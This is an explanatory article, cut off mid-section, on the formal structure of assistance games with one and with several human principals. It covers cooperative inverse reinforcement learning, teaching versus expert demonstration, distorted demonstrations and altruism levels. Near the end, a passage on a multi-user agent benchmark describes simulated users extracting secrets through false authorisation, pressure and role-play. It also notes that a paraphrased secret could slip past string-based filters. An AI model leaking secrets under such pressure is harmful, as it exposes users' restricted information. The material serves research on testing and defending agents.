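# Assistance games with several human principals: formal structure

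## Assistance games with one human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an artificial assistant who pursue the same goal, which only the person knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to study how a machine could serve people whose wishes nobody has managed to write down correctly. This is harder than it looks, because a designer who rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up also gives it an unintended reason to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In an assistance game, the designer leaves the goal unspecified. The assistant receives the same reward as the person, but starts out unsure what that reward is and has to learn it from what the person does.

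With one person, the two players always agree on which outcome is better and differ only in what they know. Much of the theory fails when a second person with different wishes joins, but the game with several people still uses nearly all the same parts as the game with one.

### Terms from decision theory and game theory

A *Markov decision process* describes a single decision-maker in a world that moves from state to state. At each step the decision-maker sees the state, takes an action and receives a reward. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see all of the state. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the part it cannot see, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each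 action, for every possible situation.

A *best response* is a policy that maximizes a player's payoff when the other players' policies are fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Assistance games with one human are *common-payoff games*, in which every player receives the same payoff. The best set of policies in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one player could gain by changing policy alone, everyone's payoff would rise, and the set would not have been the best. But players can also settle into an equilibrium that gives everyone a lower payoff than the best set does.

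### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the model its usual form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make her behaviour optimal. They found two faults in using this method for assistance. First, if the assistant adopts the inferred reward as its own, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning ends up pursuing coffee for itself. Giving the assistant the fixed objective of maximising *her* reward easily solves this. The second, more fundamental fault is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she performs the task efficiently, as if no machine were learning from her. But brewing a cup quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who knows she is teaching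 might go slowly, explain the steps, and show where she keeps the spare supplies.

So they put both parties into one game. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S, the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions.
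- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, fixes what the human wants and stays the same throughout.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution from which chance draws the first state and the reward parameter.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

At the start of the game, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the game moves to the next state. The human's policy may use θ and the whole history of play. The assistant's policy may use only the history, which records states and actions but not rewards. The assistant therefore cannot infer θ from its rewards and has to learn about it from the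 human's actions.

The shared payoff encourages the human to teach and the assistant to learn, though the tuple rewards neither directly. An assistant that knows θ better earns more, so it has a reason to watch the human closely and take actions that draw out information. The human receives the same payoff, so she has a reason to make her actions informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with principal–agent models in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee with his own desires. Here the assistant has no such desires, and any misalignment comes from the gap in information.

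In an older model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, the human follows a fixed policy that is part of the environment. The assistant therefore faces a POMDP in which only her goal is unobserved, and she cannot adjust her behaviour to an assistant that is learning. When she is a player too, finding the best pair of policies still reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP, but its action space grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) note in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

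### Paperclips and staples

A small game from the 2016 paper illustrates the incentive to teach. A human wants office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips. A batch of p paperclips and q staples, written (p, q), is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. Each player moves once. The human makes (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and the assistant sees her choice and then makes (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90). Before she moves, the assistant's belief about θ is uniform on [0, 1]. The game is a simple form of apprenticeship, with a learning phase in which she acts and a deployment phase in which the assistant acts alone.

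When the assistant moves, it will get no more evidence, so it has no reason to experiment and simply maximises expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of any batch is μp + (1 − μ)q, where μ = E[θ] is the mean of the assistant's belief. Only this mean matters, so two assistants with the same mean should act alike even if one is much more certain than the other. (Where rewards are not linear in θ, the assistant averages the reward function itself.) Ninety paperclips are worth 90μ, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − μ), and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever μ is. The assistant therefore makes paperclips if μ is above 5/9, staples if μ is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between.

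Suppose the human gives an *expert demonstration*, meaning that she maximises her own immediate reward as if no assistant were watching. Two paperclips bring her 2θ, two staples 2(1 − θ), and one of each brings 1. She makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. One of each is among her best choices only when θ = 0.5. If an assistant that expects this behaviour sees two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform on [0, 0.5), with mean 0.25, and it makes ninety staples. By the same reasoning, it makes ninety paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ = 0.5 and makes fifty of each.

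The human knows the assistant will respond this way, so she can include the effect of its response when she evaluates her own action.

| Her action | Assistant's reply | Her direct reward | Reward from the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |

The mixed pair is best when 51 is at least 92θ and at least 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). At θ = 0.49, an expert demonstrator makes two staples, earns 1.02, and then gets ninety staples worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 on the assistant's. This is *teaching*, a departure from expert demonstration that informs an assistant with the same payoff.

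The assistant's best replies do not change when she behaves like this. After (1, 1) its belief is uniform on [41/92, 51/92], with mean 0.5, so fifty of each is worth 50 and either pure batch is worth 45. After (0, 2) the mean is about 0.22 and after (2, 0) about 0.78, both well outside the middle band. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to prove that in some games expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it.

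The thresholds slightly reflect what she gives up to teach the assistant. When θ is between 4/9 and 41/92, an interval about 0.001 wide, she would prefer the assistant to make fifty of each, but she would lose more on her own move by asking for this than she would gain from it.

An assistant that learned nothing would make fifty of each and earn 50. With expert demonstrations, the expected total, including her own items, is 69. Teaching raises it to about 69.27, and an assistant that could read θ directly would reach about 69.28. So in this game nearly all the value comes from watching her at all, and teaching closes almost all of the small remaining gap. The gain from teaching occurs in the roughly eleven per cent of cases in the middle band, where it averages 2.5.

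The analysis also assumes that the two have settled on the natural code. In another equilibrium, two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". This is slightly worse for both of them, but neither can do better by switching alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal pair of policies is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before she observes θ. They leave for later work how two independent players would come to agree on it.

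### Expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid

The 2016 paper also tested the idea on a simulated navigation problem. In the first half of each episode, a simulated human steered a robot around a two-dimensional grid. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself for the second half. Each square's features depended on its distance from fixed centres, and the reward was the sum of those features weighted by θ. The robot used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator.

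Exact best responses were too expensive to compute here, so the instructive human followed an approximation. She chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path and φ_θ is the total the assistant would expect from someone with reward parameter θ. The opening term is the reward of the path. The other penalises paths that would mislead the assistant about θ, and η sets how much that counts. In the example the paper illustrates, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, and the assistant learned where that square was and little else. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward.

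Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with 3 features and with 10. They measured regret, the reward the assistant lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value, and two other measures of the estimate's error. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures in both settings. Their advantage on the two error measures was larger with 3 features, which the team took as a sign that teaching is easier with fewer features.

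A follow-up varied the noise parameter β, which sets how strongly the assistant expects the human's choices to favour higher rewards. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At β = 0 the assistant treats her actions as random and learns nothing from them. At very high β it expects only perfect paths, but many values of θ share the same perfect path, so her actions can't show the assistant which of those values is correct.

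All of this concerned a human who teaches by formula. Real people may or may not teach, and an assistant can guess wrong about which they are doing. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess does more harm. They call an assistant *literal* if it is a best response to expert-style behaviour and *pedagogic* if it is a best response to a teaching human. In any common-payoff game, they proved, the payoffs fall in this order:

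pedagogic assistant, teaching human ≥ literal assistant, teaching human ≥ literal assistant, literal human ≥ pedagogic assistant, literal human.

The proof takes three lines, one for each inequality. The pedagogic assistant is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, the teaching human does at least as well with a literal assistant as the literal human does, and the literal assistant is the best partner for a literal human. Wrongly assuming that people teach is therefore never the better of the two mistakes. (In the paperclip game it happens to cost nothing, because both assistants reply in the same way.)

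Data from sixty people recruited online were even less favourable to the pedagogic assistant. The participants moved through small grids in which each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a penalty. Some of them knew that a learner would study their path and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The literal assistant inferred the rewards at least as well as the pedagogic one even from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. One reason for the pedagogic assistant's poor showing was that the teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent while the literal one's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed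 from the model in unidentified ways.

### How far one-human games can be solved now

Until recently, the assistance games that anyone could solve had perhaps a dozen possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house on the same 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the human sees the plan. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

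A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build little or nothing, because early in training most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. Even with extra training signals, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a tree search uses those predictions to plan, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Paired with a simulated human trained on recordings of real players, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and saved the human 42 of about 200 actions. With a more lifelike simulated human, it built 26 per cent and saved about 65 of 245 actions. Assistants trained by imitation, which is how developers begin training chatbots and code-completion tools, saved four or five actions.

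Sixteen people then built houses with the different assistants. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Several remarked on how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it went on to remove others.

Laidlaw and colleagues, however, solve for a best response to a fixed model of the human. That model does not adapt to the assistant's policy, so in this respect the method is closer to the hidden-goal model than to the equilibrium in the paperclip game. The assistant can exploit only the teaching already present in the recorded play. Giving up the human's adaptation looks sensible, given what happened to the pedagogic assistant with real people.

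*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still has the human teach the assistant, but in a restricted class of games. Its example has two goals and four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places one block, then the assistant places the last. A human who wants A must place her block at the side, while one who wants B and takes no account of the assistant is indifferent and places hers there half the time. If the assistant's prior probability for A is b, then after a block at the side a literal assistant's belief in A rises to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. When b is below 1/3, that belief is still less than a half, so the assistant finishes shape B. A block on top also leads to B, so in this case no move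 gets her shape A.

One round of reasoning about each other removes the problem. A human who wants B and anticipates the assistant's slightly noisy reply does better to start on top. A block at the side then indicates A, and an assistant that expects this becomes certain of A whatever its prior. Starting on top loses her no value, since both orders of building B are equally good. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* when this kind of reasoning gives every goal its own signalling actions without sacrificing any value. They prove that in such games the resulting policies are best responses to each other and achieve the same value as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The computing time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions.

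The condition is strong. The paperclip game fails it in two ways, since three actions cannot distinguish a continuum of θ values and the middle signal slightly reduces the human's reward. The method does not yet cover actions that point to more than one goal, and it has been tested so far only on the block example, without human subjects.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also dispute the lesson that others have drawn from the earlier work on literal assistants. They argue that an assistant that reads actions as signals responds more to the human and so gives her more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. The block example gives this some support, but only when the human knows the code. If b is 0.2, and the right finished shape scores two points and the wrong one none, then with a human who knows the code, the signal-reading assistant earns 2 and the literal one 1.6. With a human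 who doesn't, the literal assistant still earns 1.6 but the signal-reading one earns only 1.2, because half the time when she wants B, she starts at the side and gets A. Whether an assistant should assume its user has learned the code depends on who will use it and for how long. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms.

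In all of these games, a single person's reward determines the payoff of both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted briefly in their 2016 discussion of related work that it would be interesting to consider an extension in which the assistant tries to maximise the collective utility of a group of humans "that may have competing objectives". They compared this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people with private information and their own interests.

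## Writing down the game when there are several humans

To extend the game to a group, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested, a modeller gives each human her own actions, reward parameter and payoff, and gives the assistant a rule for combining the humans' rewards. With N humans and one assistant, the result is a game with N + 1 players:

M = ⟨S, {A₁, …, A_N, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ₁, …, Θ_N}, {R₁, …, R_N}, W, P₀, γ⟩

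The states S and the discount factor γ are as in the one-human game, and the transition probabilities T now depend on all N + 1 actions. The other parts are:

- Aᵢ, the actions open to human i, and Aᴿ, those open to the assistant.
- Θᵢ, the possible reward parameters of human i. Her actual one is θᵢ.
- Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N, aᴿ; θᵢ), the reward of human i.
- W, the welfare function. The assistant's payoff is W(R₁, …, R_N), for example the sum.
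- P₀(s₀, θ₁, …, θ_N), the joint prior over the first state and all the reward parameters.

With N = 1 and W(R₁) = R₁, this is the one-human game again.

The modeller also has to specify what each player observes. In the basic version, each human sees only her own θᵢ, everyone sees the states and actions, and the assistant sees no rewards. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, study a general class of games with private parameters and public actions. Their players don't see their own rewards until the game ends, because a reward that depends on everyone's parameters could reveal another player's parameter. They note that rewards needn't be hidden if each depends only on the player's own parameter and the public actions. So a human who cares only about herself can safely see her reward during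 play, but one who cares about a colleague could learn the colleague's wishes from it.

### Humans demonstrate, then the assistant acts

Two papers from 2020 define a special case called *multi-principal apprenticeship learning*, in which the humans act first and the assistant acts afterwards. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) starts from a Markov decision process without a reward function. Each human i has a private reward function Rᵢ and supplies one or more trajectories, which record the states she visited and the actions she took. The assistant is a *mechanism*, a function from all these trajectories to a probability distribution over policies. It should maximise W(R₁, …, R_N), where W combines the humans' rewards, for example by taking their sum or minimum.

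One such mechanism infers each person's reward separately by inverse reinforcement learning, combines the estimates with W and plans for the result. If the inference leaves some uncertainty, the assistant should apply W to each possible set of rewards and then average the results. Suppose W is the minimum, and an option is worth 1 to one of two people and 0 to the other, with either case equally likely. Averaging first gives each person 0.5, so W is 0.5, even though the worse-off person is certain to get 0.

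The December paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), defines a simpler version of the game. Each human i gives a single trajectory τᵢ, and the assistant is a random function g that turns the N trajectories into one of its own. The July paper applies W to the rewards in each state, while the December paper applies it to each person's total reward over the trajectory. The two methods agree if W is the sum. If W is the minimum and two people each receive one point, but in different states, the July method gives zero in every state and the December method gives one.

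A human in this setting cares about her own demonstration and about what the assistant does later:

Uᵢ = κRᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τ_N))].

The *demonstration weight* κ measures how much the first part matters relative to the second. The December paper calls it β. The July paper puts weights α and 1 − α on the two parts, so κ = α/(1 − α). κ grows with the number of demonstrations she gives and shrinks with the number of times the assistant acts afterwards. If κ is zero, she gets reward only from the assistant, so her choice of demonstration affects her reward only through what the assistant learns. If the second part is missing, what the assistant learns doesn't affect her reward, and she has no reason to depart from expert demonstration.

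The other humans' trajectories appear only in the second part, inside g. That is enough to create a game between people who never interact directly, as a two-person version of the paperclip game shows. Ann and Bea each make two items for themselves. The assistant then makes one batch that counts in full for both, choosing it to maximise the sum of their rewards. It assumes both demonstrations are expert ones, so it estimates a person's mean θ as 0.75 if she makes two paperclips, 0.5 if she makes one of each and 0.25 if she makes two staples. It averages the two means and applies the same cut-offs as before, making only staples below 4/9, only paperclips above 5/9 and the mixed batch in between.

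Ann's θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly better. With κ = 1, her totals are:

| Ann makes | If Bea makes two paperclips | If Bea makes two staples |
|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 47.84 | 51.04 |
| one of each | 47.80 | 44.20 |
| two staples | 50.96 | 44.16 |

Ann's best demonstration depends on Bea's. If Bea makes staples, Ann should make the paperclips she prefers. If Bea makes paperclips, Ann does best by making staples, because the assistant then makes the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, instead of ninety paperclips, worth 46.8. Making staples in this case is a *distorted action*, a departure from expert demonstration that moves the assistant towards one person's interest and away from others'. If Bea's θ is 0.9, Ann gains 3.12 from the switch and Bea loses 31. Ann would stick to paperclips only if κ were above 40.

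### Timing, knowledge and correlation

In this example, the choices about timing and information matter because they affect how well Ann can predict what Bea will do. If Bea gives an expert demonstration, Ann gains from distorting her own only if she thinks the chance that Bea will make paperclips is above about 69 per cent.

Suppose they move at the same time, their parameters are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and neither knows the other's. Ann then puts the chance at 50 per cent and makes paperclips. Expert demonstration is best for every value of θ, so two expert demonstrators and this assistant are in a Nash equilibrium. The teaching from the one-human game disappears, because a person who makes one of each leaves the decision to her colleague.

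If Bea goes first, Ann sees her make two paperclips and makes staples, as would anyone in Ann's place with a θ between 0.5 and about 0.553. Ann would do the same if they moved simultaneously but she knew Bea's θ beforehand. Correlation between their θs can be enough by itself to change Ann's choice. If colleagues' θs fall on the same side of 0.5 eight times in ten, Ann can infer from her own θ that Bea will probably make paperclips, and she distorts her demonstration even though they move simultaneously.

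Acting in turn can also lead to *herding*, an effect studied in work that Vasal and colleagues point to, in which people hold private hints about a common unknown and later movers follow earlier ones. The basic assistance game avoids this because each human already knows what she wants and doesn't need to watch the others to find out.

Independence also simplifies the beliefs. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) relies on the fact that when parameters are independent, a player's own parameter gives her no extra information about the others'. Everyone can then use one common belief, which splits into a separate distribution for each player. For ten people with ten possible parameters each, this belief takes 90 numbers, compared with almost ten billion for an arbitrary joint distribution. The split requires each person to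 act only on her own parameter and the public history. If Ann knows what Bea wants, Ann's actions also carry information about Bea, and the separate distributions are no longer enough.

With correlated parameters, each human starts with a private belief about the others' parameters, and may need beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) shows that this chain stops at the second step if the players' private signals are conditionally independent, because a player's belief about the others' beliefs is then a publicly known function of her own belief.

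### When everyone still has the same payoff

The game remains common-payoff if every human's payoff matches the assistant's, up to a positive multiple and an added constant, neither of which affects anyone's choices. This can happen in two ways. The humans may have identical reward functions, in which case the sum is N times the reward they share and the minimum is that reward itself. Or they may want different things for themselves while each cares only about the total W, so that Ann counts Bea's reward just as the assistant does. Each person then still has private information about her own part of the total and a reason to teach it.

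In apprenticeship learning, humans with identical tastes can still have different payoffs, because each human's payoff includes only her own demonstration. Suppose Ann and Bea both have a θ of 0.49, and everyone knows that they share the same θ, but the assistant doesn't know its value. Either of them could make a mixed pair to inform the assistant, but this would reduce her own direct reward by 0.02, so each would rather the other did it. Their payoffs are the same only if each also counts the direct reward from the other's demonstration, and if they have the same θ in every draw that the prior allows.

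Outside these cases the game is general-sum, or "no longer fully cooperative", as Fickinger and colleagues put it in December. The humans may still want the same outcome in a particular play of the game. If Ann's θ were 0.8 and Bea's 0.9, for example, both would want ninety paperclips, and two honest demonstrations would get them.

### Degrees of altruism

Between caring only about oneself and caring about the total there is a continuous range. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it with one number per person. Let rᵢ be what person i wants for herself. Her effective reward is

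Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(N − 1)) Σ rₖ, summed over the other people k,

where λᵢ is her *altruism level*. If everyone's level is −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and the humans are pure opponents. At 0 they are selfish. If everyone's level is N − 1, each person's effective reward is the plain sum, which gives a common payoff when W is the sum too. A level of 1 means that someone weighs her own reward equally with the average of the others', and this produces a common payoff only when there are two people.

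Other work uses a scale that leaves out spite. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) puts weight 1 − α on a player's own cost and α on the cost to society. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same mixture, applied to payoffs. When social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs, α equals λ/(N − 1).

A little altruism can change behaviour long before the players' payoffs coincide. If Bea's θ is 0.9, Ann goes back to making paperclips once her λ passes about 0.1, because Bea's loss of 31 then counts for more than Ann's gain of 3.12. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) gives a general measure of this kind, the smallest share of social welfare that must be added to the players' payoffs before some equilibrium is socially optimal. For two-person dilemmas, Xu and colleagues derive a threshold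 using the logarithms of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 4, defecting against a cooperator gives 5 and being the lone cooperator gives 1, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at an α of about 0.16.

The modeller must also decide whether W adds up effective rewards or only what people want for themselves. Suppose Ann's level is 1 and Bea's is 0. The sum of their effective rewards is r_Ann + 2r_Bea, so the assistant would give Ann half as much weight as Bea because Ann is more generous. Adding up only the rᵢ avoids this, but the assistant must then work out how much of each person's behaviour comes from what they want for themselves and how much from concern for others.

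Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this separation is possible if each person is observed in two different groups whose effects on her situation differ enough. They tested their method on three simulated chefs, who worked two per shift in a small kitchen with 3,420 states. The chefs were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The program estimated their rewards and altruism levels from 1,000 recorded trajectories, then supplied an artificial partner set to various levels of altruism towards a selfish chef. The researchers compared the chef's value with what a partner given the true rewards would have achieved. On their scale, the error was 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairings and 0.33 when they covered only one. With a competing method that did not separate the two motives, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes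 did harm.

These results assume that the chefs know each other's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis think this is reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and they need the assumption because the chefs' behaviour would otherwise change as they got to know one another. In Ann's case, the same knowledge makes distortion worthwhile.

### A language-model agent with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, define a game of this sort for an agent that serves several people in an organisation. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to limits on who may learn what. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, specifies the parts of the game differently for each of its three tests.

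| | Following instructions | Controlling access | Scheduling a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user wants | a reply that meets her stated constraints | the contents of a restricted resource | a time that suits her |
| What the agent can't see | nothing relevant | users' private goals and tasks | availability, in half the cases |
| Whose wishes count | higher authority wins conflicts | only users on the resource's list get access | required attendees must be able to come |
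| Scenarios | 1,298 for carrying out requests, 304 for selecting them | 216 | 216 |

Only the meeting test with hidden availability closely resembles an assistance game, because the agent has to find out what people want. In the instruction test, users state what they want openly, so the agent only has to decide whose request takes priority. The access test reverses the usual position because the agent holds the important secret, and some users try to extract it with false authorisation, pressure or role-play. In the conversational tests, another language model plays the users, following scripts and personas. These simulated users are therefore closer to the fixed human of the older hidden-goal model than to players choosing best responses.

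Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average score, 90.5 out of 100, followed by Claude-Sonnet-5 with 87.0. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2 to 91.2. In the access test, GPT-5.6-Sol withheld secret information from unauthorised users almost perfectly (99.9) but gave authorised users the information they were entitled to only 60.4 per cent of the time. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 found a valid time in 85.2 per cent of cases when everyone announced their availability and in 75.0 per cent when it had to ask for it.

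In the paper's controls on four older models, the extent to which the number of users caused these failures differed by test. The effect was clear for meetings, where every model's success rose by 15 to 32 points when one organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints. In the access test, all four models served authorised users better when other people weren't in the conversation, but the effect on secrecy varied. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when other people were present but leaked in 32 per cent of episodes when alone with an attacker, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5 kept secrets better alone. For conflicting instructions, presenting a top-ranked user's request by itself helped two models, made no real difference to the third and hurt the fourth. The drop under conflict therefore can't be attributed simply to the presence of several people, and some of it may come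 from harder requests. The absolute meeting scores also depend on the user simulator, and a weaker one lowered them by 3 to 28 points.

A follow-up, *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026), moves part of the specification out of the language model. It derives each user's weight from her authority and turns the core goals of the highest-ranked users into hard constraints. Ordinary program code sets everyone's permissions before the model drafts a separate reply for each user, and more code then replaces any reply that contains a forbidden string with a refusal. On four models, this setup met the privacy goal under every attack in Muses-Bench, raised the utility score by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and improved instruction-following by up to 48.9 percentage points. The privacy result is not very surprising, because the benchmark detects leaks largely by searching for the same kind of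 string that the code blocks, so a reply that paraphrased a secret could get past both the code and the benchmark.

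## Checking whether the game still reduces to a single-agent planning problem

Existing planning methods can, at least in principle, solve an assistance game with one human, because the game reduces to a single-agent POMDP. The reduction relies on the shared payoff. It also holds for a few kinds of game with several humans, but not in the usual case, where each human wants something different for herself.

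### The coordinator and its prescriptions

The idea comes from control engineering, where Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied teams of controllers who share a cost but see different things. A good action depends on what each controller has seen privately, so a central planner without that information can't choose the team's actions directly. The paper therefore introduces an imaginary *coordinator* who sees only what all the controllers see. The coordinator gives each controller a *prescription*, a function that assigns an action to each possible value of her private information. She then takes the action assigned to the value she actually has.

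In their smallest example, two controllers see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each then picks an action. All signals and actions are binary. Each controller can face four combinations of signals, so she has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and a brute-force search must evaluate 16² = 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so the coordinator evaluates 32 pairs in all. Both searches find the same minimum expected cost, because every pair of strategies corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

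Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this to the assistance game, where the only private information is the human's θ. At each step the coordinator sees the state and all past actions. It then chooses a prescription for the human, which assigns an action to every possible θ, and an ordinary action for the assistant, which has no private information. After the human acts, the coordinator rules out every θ to which the prescription assigned a different action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the one-human paperclip game, for example, the best prescription assigns two staples to every θ below 41/92, so if the human makes two staples, the coordinator's belief becomes uniform over the values of θ below 41/92.

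This distribution is the *common belief*. In the one-human game it is also the assistant's own belief, since the assistant has seen everything the coordinator has. Together with the current state, the common belief contains everything from the past that matters for future rewards. An individual player has no such summary. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that from one controller's point of view the expected future cost depends on the strategies the others have used and will use, so she can't work out her best action one situation at a time. The coordinator doesn't have this problem because it chose everyone's prescriptions.

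The result is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Its action is a prescription plus an assistant action, so it has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| actions. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same expected reward. The game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state, the common belief and, in the human's case, θ.

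### What the reduction saves

In a general *decentralised POMDP*, the players share a payoff but each keeps receiving private observations. A prescription must then give an action for every sequence of observations a player might have had, and the coordinator's hidden state has to include those sequences. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that two players with two actions and two possible observations per step have 16,384 joint policies over three steps. The number rises doubly exponentially with the length of the game. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

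An assistance game is easier to solve because the human learns θ at the start and nothing private after that. The hidden state therefore stays the same size however long the game lasts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as an exponential reduction in complexity. This reduction requires both players to see the whole world state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of it, which makes finding an optimal pair of policies NEXP-hard again.

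Even the reduced problem can be enormous, because the coordinator's number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible goals θ. With three human actions, three assistant actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator has 177,147 actions at every step. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a single prescription would be a list of about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

Some of the difficulty arises even in short games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated games in which each round consists of one human action and one reply from the assistant. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| pairs of policies for such a round. They prove that no algorithm with a polynomial running time per round can reliably learn to get more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's reward. The proof assumes that the complexity classes RP and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Their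 own algorithms reach that fraction, partly by searching over the assistant's policies alone, because once the assistant's replies are fixed, the human's best action can be found separately for each θ.

### Letting the human choose for herself

Malik and colleagues had already used the same observation in longer games. The coordinator's action space is so large because each of its actions is a whole prescription. But a human who knows the state, her own θ and the assistant's plan can work out her action without help, and a planner can predict her choice.

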